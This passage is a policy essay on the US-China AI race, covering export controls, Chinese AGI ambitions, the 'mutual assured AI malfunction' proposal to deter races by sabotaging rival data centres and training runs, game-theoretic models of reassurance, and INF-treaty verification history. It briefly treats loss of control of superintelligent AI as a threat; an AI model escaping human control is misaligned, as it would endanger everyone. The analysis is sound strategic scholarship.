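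The controls probably slow Chinese companies down. Citing unnamed sources, the Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Beijing company Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost all remote access.

American leaders have made it easier to sell H200s to China, which they would hardly have done if they were sure that national survival depended on these chips. Trade and diplomacy clearly matter to them too. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one chip buyer to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. "I understand both sides of it," he said. He doesn't sound as if he thinks a Chinese lead would end American independence,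 although some of his officials may.

### What Beijing is trying to build

Sheehan told Thompson that Xi Jinping expects AI to improve a huge number of industries. China's biggest AI policy of recent years is called "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. Sheehan thinks AI is now "far and away" the technology that Chinese leaders care about most, but they do not judge each advance by whether it brings AGI closer, as Americans tend to. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials who want AI to be widely used in ways they can monitor and steer.

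The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reached a more guarded conclusion. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet".

Chinese companies are more ambitious. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng appeared committed to building AGI, and Moonshot has the same goal. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That would matter a lot, because the fear of losing control is mostly about systems far beyond human ability. Chow (2026) describes in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* how Chinese developers are trying to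 catch up on AI that improves itself.

China has built far fewer data centres than the United States and has much less computing power. Because export controls limit the chips China can buy, it is hard to tell from outside whether Beijing has little ambition to race or too few chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different direction of Chinese development to both industry constraints and government policy. The controls therefore make it harder for Americans to learn what China would do without them.

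The two countries may also be trying to build different things. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to come gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden leap in software. China is strong in robotics but short of chips, and America is strong in chips but weaker in robotics. Qian concludes that if each side imagines human-level AI in terms of what it already has, neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

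American and Chinese public models are fairly close in capability. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), an essay by the Chinese writer Zhou Li, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked fourth out of 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis. Zhou, who has an interest in presenting China favourably, sees the gap closing. American companies have released stronger models since then, and at the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. Such rankings leave out the models that companies keep private, which are the ones a suspicious government would worry about.

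Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu also publish the weights of their leading models, which lets anyone run them. A government that saw these models as a route to military dominance would probably not allow this. But companies have more reason to publish when they are behind, and Beijing could stop the practice if a Chinese company took the lead.

Some official Chinese writing now treats losing control of AI as a serious danger. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), also on the *Qiushi* website, warns that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considered an earlier version of this warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But *Qiushi* did not call for slower development, and its view may not be government policy.

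### The case for winning

The argument that America must win does not depend on Beijing racing today. AGI is already becoming a higher priority in China, and if America slowed down and Chinese leaders then decided to race, America might not be able to recover its lead. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies see themselves as "fast followers" who can build on American work on alignment and security. If he is right, a Chinese company that took the lead would have nobody to copy safety methods from.

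Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large lead in AI would make America safer, because the country could use part of the lead to make its systems safe and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Matthew Rendall and his co-authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, accept in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this fear is reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home.

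They also question whether China would wait while America pulled ahead, and whether Washington would use its lead for safety. Hegseth's statement suggests it might not. The size of the lead is another problem. A six-month lead allows at most six months of extra safety work before China catches up, and less if America wants to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner's plan makes more sense if the lead is several years.

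### A belief that could make itself true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and his co-authors think that some of these people probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the Chinese threat on purpose. The American law professors Arbel and Tokson add that the story could start a spiral and come true, because each country may take the other's investment as a sign of aggression.

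Fear could drive a race even among people who doubt that China is racing. CNAS, for example, recommends holding planning exercises on how America might stop China from building AGI, and preparing to steal the technology if China gets there first. These are sensible precautions for a government that fears being second, but a Chinese analyst who read them would have good reason to recommend the same things.

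So far there is better evidence of American alarm than of a Chinese response to it. Beijing has become more interested in AGI, but so have others as the technology has improved. To show a spiral, historians would need evidence that Chinese officials wanted AGI because they feared America was building it.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that there is little to win. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If Chinese companies learn this much from American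 ones, American companies that race ahead also speed up their Chinese rivals.

Arbel and Tokson recognise one serious exception, AI that improves itself. They expect diminishing returns, and think rivals would catch up once their own systems began to do the same. But if China is six months behind and self-improvement makes research ten times faster, America would make five years' worth of progress at the old rate before China reached the same point. China would still be six months behind, but those six months could matter far more than they do now. Chow reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that one of its models was edging closer to this kind of self-improvement, so the exception may soon be the main case.

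Calling the race a fiction is therefore too strong. Companies in both countries are trying to build AGI, and a short lead might one day be decisive. Ó hÉigeartaigh is more justified in saying that nobody has shown that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence.

### Three dangers

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that such a race is avoidable and that starting one would bring three dangers: America might lose, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of AI.

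War is a danger partly because AI is hard to measure. Governments can count missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise, so each side could reasonably think it was ahead. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer networks. The two governments could then go to war because both expected to win. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

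A government might also attack preventively if it thought its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage. Rendall and his co-authors think this is somewhat less likely while many policymakers still treat superintelligence as science fiction, because few leaders would risk nuclear war over something they do not believe in. But this disbelief also makes policymakers careless about losing control of AI. If evidence of an intelligence explosion convinced them, they would have more reason both to be careful and to attack.

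### Jervis's two conditions

Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when nobody could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and attackers had the advantage. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are very hard to tell apart. A data centre that trains a model to design medicines can also train one to find submarines, and it looks the same from outside. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Checking what a rival is doing would therefore mean looking into its commercial and military secrets.

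Even work that sounds defensive can be ambiguous. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help a country repair its own computers or break into someone else's. AI has no obvious equivalent of Russia's defensive broad-gauge railways.

Whether AI gives attackers a lasting advantage is much less certain. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that even AGI could find and destroy a well-protected nuclear force. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off computer networks. Sheehan says nuclear specialists find Bessent's scenario very hard to accept. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might not always succeed.

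If Fearon is right, the AI rivalry resembles what Jervis thought was the usual situation in history, in which offensive and defensive weapons look alike but defence has some advantage. That would be tense but manageable. However, leaders act on what they believe, as Europeans did in 1914 when they expected a short war. Karl Mueller makes the same point about AGI in the RAND collection, arguing that a country might attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. A government that shares Bessent's view will behave as if it were in Jervis's most dangerous world, even if engineers tell it otherwise.

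### Would going faster be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist whose paper is in the same collection, thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to building it. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's forces and had repeated crises. In her view, a long wait gives governments more chances to miscalculate, so faster progress could be safer if each side could see roughly what the other was doing. AGI might then help leaders by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

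The argument has some force. If every year of uncertainty carried a 1 percent chance of war, shortening the period from 20 years to 10 would cut the total risk from 18 percent to just under 10. But if hurrying also added a risk of some equally bad disaster, it would make the world safer only if that added risk was below about 10 percent. Kreps does not try to estimate the added risk. Miles Brundage, who writes about AI policy, argues in the same collection that competition is already causing companies to neglect safety and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves.

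Kreps's argument also depends on governments seeing each other's progress, and she admits that a country that revealed its work could lose out to one that did not. A race gives both sides more reason to hide what they are doing. American fears of a missile gap subsided because satellites photographed the Soviet launch sites, not because either side built missiles faster. In 2025, Kreps also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Many experts now expect it within a decade, which would shorten the long, uncertain wait she wanted to avoid.

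### Rivalry between the companies

The suspicion that someone worse will build powerful AI first arose among the companies before it arose between the governments. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men founded with others in 2015. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, which has long argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

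Each founder may have been right about the others, but each new company also added a competitor. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, going from two fully hostile teams to three can raise the chance of disaster from zero to 33 percent. But the model treats all teams as equally careful, and Anthropic argues that it is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic could be right to compete if it persuades others to copy its precautions, or if it wins.

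Like a state, a company that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals. It also has to keep its investors and best researchers, who, unlike an army, can leave for a competitor. But a company that falls behind may lose only money. Arbel and Tokson point out that customers switch easily between models and that the companies change places on the leaderboards every month, so a few months' delay need not be fatal.

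The biggest difference is that the American companies have a government above them. Herz blamed the security dilemma on the absence of such an authority. Washington could impose the same safety rules on all the companies, so that none would fall behind another by obeying. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all supported a slowdown, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). If they meant it, their rivalry is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, and a common rule would give them what they want.

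Fear of China is the main argument against such a rule, and some of that fear comes from the AI industry. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Technology companies know more about AI than the officials they advise, and they profit if those officials decide to race. The US Air Force was in a similar position when it estimated how many missiles the Soviets had.

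The companies may still be right about China. If Washington slowed all the American companies down, Chinese companies would keep working and might catch up. But the more the Chinese companies depend on copying American models, the more they would slow down too.

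## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

If Washington and Beijing do not trust each other to hold back, each could threaten to wreck the other's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such threats could keep both countries from racing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

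### The argument for MAIM

The argument has five steps:

1. A state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence fears for its survival. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.
2. The threatened state can disrupt the project, by means ranging from covert sabotage to missile strikes on data centres.
3. The rival cannot reliably prevent this. A large underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction.
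4. Both sides know all this.
5. Each side expects to lose any project that looks like a bid for dominance, so neither races.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers can already deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and only need to recognise it. They reject a voluntary moratorium because neither side could check that the other was complying, and an American Manhattan Project for AI because China could see it from space and attack it. They do not want the standoff to last for decades. They think the threat of sabotage would push both sides to accept inspections, which would make it safer to develop more capable AI.

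The historical examples support the first step of the argument better than the last. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union. American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries acquired nuclear weapons. The Stuxnet computer worm did damage Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

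### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What a state threatens** | The rival's cities and people | The rival's AI project |
| **When it carries out the threat** | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **What triggers it** | Nuclear explosions, or missiles in flight | A judgement that the rival is too close to superintelligence |
| **What makes the threat last** | Weapons that can survive a first strike | Continued access to a vulnerable project |

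Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, so a state with secure weapons can wait until somebody attacks it. MAIM relies instead on preventive attack, because a rival that already has superintelligence may be able to protect its data centres or disable the other state's forces, which would make the threat worthless.

Under MAIM, states have something like second-strike capability, but only in a narrow sense. A state that lost its data centres could still sabotage its rival's, because its missiles and spies would be elsewhere. The threat of retaliation might discourage unprovoked sabotage, but it would not help against a rival that already had superintelligence. This protection could also weaken if states came to depend on AI for cyberattacks, because wrecking a rival's data centres would then disarm it.

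Hendrycks and his co-authors compare MAIM to the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences, and they want a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. But that treaty kept cities exposed while both sides protected their weapons, and a data centre training a superintelligence is more like a weapon than a city. Leaving it exposed, like leaving bombers on open airfields, rewards whoever attacks first. MAIM would bring back this incentive, which secure retaliatory forces had mostly removed.

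Mistakes would probably do less damage under MAIM, however. Destroying the wrong data centre would be far less harmful than launching nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm, particularly if governments built data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. The greater danger is how the victim might respond.

If MAIM worked, states would rarely need to carry out their threats. Root reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in a model of the American-Chinese race. In its simplest version, the two states play a prisoner's dilemma and both choose sabotage, although cooperation would give them the most economic growth. Repeating the game and allowing pre-emptive strikes both make the rivalry worse in this model, even though repetition often helps cooperation.

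### Seeing a race in time

A nuclear explosion is hard to miss, but governments may struggle to tell whether a rival's AI project is six months or six years from superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they would rely too much on counting chips and data centres. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage the service, yet it might miss a Chinese breakthrough in algorithms. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model, which had cost much less to develop than leading American ones.

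Even a government that reasons correctly could attack a harmless project. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance that China is secretly racing. China would certainly stockpile chips if it were, and would have a 30 percent chance of doing so for other reasons if it were not. Seeing a stockpile should raise Washington's suspicion to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3),

or 27 percent. If Washington thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be five times as bad as the consequences of sabotaging the project, sabotage is the better choice whenever its suspicion is above 20 percent. It would therefore attack, and nearly three times out of four China would not have been racing.

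Each side might also attack because it expected the other to. AI Frontiers describes a spiral, much like the one in Schelling's burglar story, in which a state reasons that its rival will attack if the rival thinks the state is close to superintelligence, so the state should attack first.

Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that states must distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's code and report only whether the rival is complying with agreed limits, without revealing secrets. An article in AI Frontiers objects that such systems do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

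Spying might fill some of the gap. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews both sides of the debate, including critics at RAND and a reply by Hendrycks and a colleague. Delaney thinks security at American AI companies is probably too weak to stop China from following their progress. If AI takes months or years to go from automating research to superintelligence, China would have time to react. But it would still have to predict what the finished system could do, which is much harder than tracking a project's progress. A spy who can monitor a project can also steal from it, so the Americans might not believe that China was only watching.

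### Vague red lines and covert attacks

Progress towards superintelligence is gradual, so it is unclear when a rival should intervene. The United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that a threat can work without a precise limit. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone must do before a member country shoots it down, but Russia would probably send more drones if it knew they would never be shot down.

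China could also show where its limits were by starting with mild sabotage and increasing it if the Americans continued. This resembles Schelling's brinkmanship, but sabotage would put no pressure on the Americans if they never noticed it, just as the danger aboard B-59 put none on Kennedy because he didn't know about it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side to make its readiness for sabotage so well known that nobody misreads an attack. This is incompatible with their recommendation to develop cyberattacks that leave few traces. They recommend such attacks partly because a training run can fail for ordinary reasons, which would help to hide the sabotage. A company that did not realise it had been attacked would try again. If a run failed by accident, the company's government might blame the rival and retaliate. This would be a misunderstanding in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sense, because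 the rival would not know what it was supposed to have done.

Open attacks avoid this confusion but are more likely to start a war.

### Delay and escalation

Sabotage might only postpone a project. Delaney notes that the United States could respond by moving its AI work underground or spreading it over many sites. The counterargument is that this would be expensive and take years, giving China time to catch up. The Americans might also hesitate to rely on a model for military work if they suspected China had tampered with it.

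But if China used the delay to get ahead, the United States would have good reason to sabotage China's project in return. Delaney therefore thinks a frightened China would probably offer to limit its own AI too. Without such an agreement, China might have to keep attacking. If each attack delayed the Americans by six months, a ten-year delay would take 20 attacks. If each attack had a 2 percent chance of starting a war, the total risk of war would be about 33 percent.

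A missile strike on American soil would carry a much higher risk than that. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a major war against each other, and Beijing might expect fierce retaliation. Rival governments have long tolerated each other's cyberattacks and spying, but not missile strikes on their companies. Not every country is spared such strikes. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, neither of which has nuclear weapons.

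Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states could usually use less violent methods than missile strikes. A rival would find threats of milder attacks more believable, but it could also repair or ignore the damage more easily, so the threats would deter it less.

Beijing may also see no need to attack. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because they expect to make better use of it. They would then want to copy American research rather than destroy it.

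### A one in four chance

Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each one is if the ones before it are true:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent).
- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

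Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes, since raising every estimate by ten points would give 39 percent and lowering every estimate by ten points would give 15 percent. The second and third claims are also hard to separate, since China is more likely to attack if it expects the Americans to give way.

Delaney's second claim is about actual attacks, so the 25 percent is largely the chance that China could force the Americans to stop a race that had already begun. That is probably harder than deterring them from starting one. If the Americans foresaw this and never raced, MAIM would have worked as intended, but Delaney does not estimate the chance of that separately.

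To judge whether MAIM would be desirable, Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown that gives researchers more time to make AI safe, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not stop. People who expect a race to end in loss of control may think sabotage is worth some risk of war. Those who fear nuclear war most, or trust the United States to build superintelligence safely, would rather China did not attempt sabotage.

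### Would nuclear weapons still work?

The first step of the MAIM argument rests on the assumption that a state with superintelligence could dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike are part of a wider argument against this assumption. To escape retaliation, the state with superintelligence would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

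A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. If it had a thousand essential steps, each with an independent 99.9 percent chance of working, the whole operation would have only a 37 percent chance of success. Without a test, the attacker could not be sure of that figure. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that AI could make the oceans "transparent" and reveal every submarine. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that countries could then move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

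Missile defence has similar problems. The defender has to stop nearly every warhead, while the attacker can add decoys or deliver bombs without missiles, for example by smuggling them into the country. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

If a state can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, a richer and more advanced rival cannot conquer it. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so a state that cares more about the outcome can make up for having weaker armed forces. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

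Fearon recognises that his argument would fail against an AI that could control people's minds, including those of generals. But he thinks people cannot usefully debate policy if they can imagine any power they like for AI. Nobody could safely race to get a mind-controlling AI, since they could not trust even their own government with it.

Fearon's argument is strong against the fear of conquest, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also rests on the fear of losing control of an AI. A nuclear arsenal cannot deter an AI that nobody controls, and Fearon says he has no considered view on that danger. A government could therefore accept his argument about retaliation and still want to stop a reckless rival. But if it feared loss of control that much, it would also have good reason to slow its own project.

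### Fear of a rival's lead

Leaders might attack even if Fearon is right, because they would act on their beliefs about AI. In a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash find that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and think the first country to develop AGI will keep its lead.

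Warning governments about superintelligence can backfire. Persuading Beijing that American superintelligence would mean China's defeat might strengthen MAIM, but it also gives Beijing a reason to race.

Evidence about how officials would behave is thin. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which someone acting as the national security adviser leads participants in discussing an imagined AI crisis that threatens American security. Such exercises can show how people reason about a crisis, but the participants do not face the consequences of a war that their advice might start.

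American analysts have begun to discuss real attacks. The CNAS report that recommended an exercise on stopping China from building AGI also raised the possibility of strikes on Chinese data centres. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, reports that many people criticised the idea as reckless. MAIM depends on China knowing that the United States might attack, so in theory such publicity should help to deter a race. It could also persuade Chinese leaders to protect their data centres, or to finish building AGI before the Americans are ready to attack.

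Threats of sabotage could also make a state rush, because a government that expected to lose its project next year would want to finish it this year. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues much as Tan did that states will launch unsafe AGI to keep their rivals from launching first. MAIM could add to this pressure, and might then make a race more careless instead of preventing it.

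### Surviving a rival's lead

Secure second-strike forces made nuclear rivals safer because neither would lose everything if the other struck first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies this idea to AI, proposing that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also includes resilience in a proposal for mutual restraint.

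A state that can survive its rival's lead has less reason to attack, but resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects remain easy to sabotage. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies, because weaker security would let rivals watch and disrupt their work without using missiles. But Hendrycks and his co-authors also want companies to protect their models from terrorists. Some security measures could keep out terrorists but not a foreign intelligence service, though companies would find it hard to limit themselves to those.

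In Mueller's view, protection is expensive, and an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected. If an attempt costs almost nothing, as some cyberattacks do, even a tiny chance of success may make it worthwhile.

Protecting data centres can also frighten a rival. If the United States moved its largest ones underground, it might only want them to survive an attack, but China could not rule out that the United States was preparing to race without fear of sabotage. China would then have a reason to attack before construction was finished.

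## How suspicion has been reduced, and what could be checked in AI

Words alone would do little to reassure China if the United States moved its data centres underground. A concession is more persuasive if an aggressive state would not make it. Kydd (2000) found in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that such concessions can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

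### A gesture of the right size

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version of Kydd's model. In the second round, a peaceful state gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from exploiting a rival that holds back. For an aggressive state, these payoffs are reversed. A state that holds back when its rival does not loses 1, and if neither holds back, both get 0. The first round is the same game with every payoff multiplied by *α*, so *α* measures how much a state risks by holding back in that round.

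Let *t* be the chance that the rival is peaceful. An aggressive state might hold back in the first round to fool a peaceful rival and exploit it in the second. Pretending costs *α* whoever the rival is, because the aggressive state gets *α* instead of 2*α* from a peaceful rival and −*α* instead of 0 from an aggressive one. It gains 2 later if the rival is peaceful. Pretending therefore pays only if

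*α* < 2*t*.

A peaceful state that makes the gesture gains *α* now and 2 later if its rival is peaceful too, but loses *α* if the rival is aggressive. The gesture is worth the risk if *t*(*α* + 2) is greater than (1 − *t*)*α*, or

*α*(1 − 2*t*) < 2*t*.

| Chance that the rival is peaceful | Aggressive states stop pretending above | Peaceful states stop taking the risk above |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | *α* = 0.2 | *α* = 0.25 |
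| **25%** | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 |
| **33%** | *α* = 0.67 | *α* = 2 |

If *t* is one third and *α* is 1, peaceful states make the gesture and aggressive ones do not, so each side learns which type the other is. Kydd concluded that peaceful states can always find a suitable gesture, however suspicious they are. But the range of suitable gestures gets very narrow when trust is low. When trust is 10 percent, a gesture of 0.19 is too small to prove anything and one of 0.26 is too dangerous to make.

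Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for money. When *α* was 0.2, peaceful players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative opening moves. When *α* was 2, they made nearly 85 percent, so costlier gestures were better evidence of peaceful intent. But when only a third of players were peaceful, pairs of peaceful players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at middling stakes, where the model had predicted complete success in some cases.

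### Gorbachev's concessions

*Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) describes officials in Reagan's first administration who thought even Soviet compliance with arms treaties was a cover for cheating, much as Dulles had explained away Soviet concessions in the 1950s. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, believed both countries were caught in a spiral. He also accepted that the Soviet army's offensive posture gave the West good reason to be afraid.

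In 1986 Gorbachev agreed to on-site inspections under a new agreement on military activities in Europe, although the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB opposed them. Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of "state treason". In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal on medium-range missiles also restrict Reagan's missile defence programme. That summer he accepted inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and offered to give up the missiles in Asia as well as those in Europe.

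Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Pershing IIs that had worried Andropov. Although Washington had not matched Gorbachev's concessions, it had not exploited them. Abraham Sofaer, a State Department lawyer, recalled that the administration had decided not to undermine the Soviet system or boast when Moscow gave way.

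The Soviets gave up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, but an aggressive Soviet leader might have accepted that to get rid of the Pershings. Moscow also kept long-range missiles that could hit Western Europe. By Kydd's test, the treaty was therefore weaker evidence of peaceful aims than it would seem from the missile counts alone.

A year later, in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)* (1988), Gorbachev announced cuts that did not depend on any Western response. The Soviet armed forces would lose 500,000 people. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under attack, which an army needs much more for invading than for defending. He said the remaining forces would become "unambiguously defensive". The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika*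 put the total cut at 10,000 tanks.

Sceptics pointed out that the Soviet armed forces would still be more than twice the size of America's. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* added that Moscow was running short of recruits anyway. An introduction to the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* reports that some officials in the new Bush administration suspected a scheme to divide NATO.

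The shortage of recruits mattered because it made the cuts a smaller sacrifice, so an aggressive leader might have made them too. Suppose an analyst saw a 20 percent chance that Gorbachev was peaceful, and thought a peaceful leader would certainly make the cuts. If an aggressive leader in the same position had a 50 percent chance of making them, the analyst should raise that estimate only to 33 percent. If the aggressive leader had a 5 percent chance of making them, the estimate should rise to 83 percent.

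The events of 1989 were harder to dismiss. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February, and later that year Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. An aggressive state would hardly have given up the territory from which it could attack the West. The National Security Archive (2008) argues that President Bush delayed arms reductions by at least a year by deciding to review policy first.

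### Inside the missile factory

Lajoie, who commanded the American inspectors, writes in *The INF Treaty* that they had 60 days in the summer of 1988 to visit all 133 declared facilities and check the Soviet inventory. The Soviets first said that the SS-20, their main medium-range missile, was too unstable to remove from its canister. Eventually they took one out and separated its two stages so that the Americans could weigh and measure them.

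Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed. The Americans burned the fuel out of the Pershings' motors and crushed the casings, and they sawed their cruise missiles in half. The two sides removed the warheads first, so the treaty did not reduce their number. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States destroyed its last Pershing II on 6 May 1991, and the Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 six days later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) gives a total of 2,692 missiles destroyed, 1,846 of them Soviet.

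The hardest problem was at Votkinsk, a plant in the Urals that had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a legal long-range missile. The second stages of the two missiles differed in size by no more than six inches. About 30 Americans lived at the plant and checked what left it, using cameras, ground sensors and an infrared device that measured each load. They could have a canister opened up to eight times a year, and they were about to install an X-ray machine. A similar group of Soviets watched a plant in Magna, Utah.

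The treaty let inspectors visit only the listed sites, where they looked for large objects with an obvious shape.

### Reassurance or weakness?

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that economic decline drove the Soviet retreat. In the early 1980s defence took 15 to 20 percent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share, and growth had been slowing for two decades. Even hardliners saw the problem. Dmitry Yazov, a defence minister who joined the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, later said, "We simply lacked the power to oppose" the Western countries. Akhromeyev also wrote that the country could no longer afford the confrontation. Their testimony is more convincing because both men had good reason to blame Gorbachev instead.

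English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that this account neglects the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. Wheeler and colleagues accept that Soviet weakness made Gorbachev's policy possible, but think his main rivals for the leadership in 1985 would probably have continued the confrontation. Decline can also make a state more dangerous. In 1983 the KGB was using its computer model of Soviet decline to judge when a first strike might be justified.

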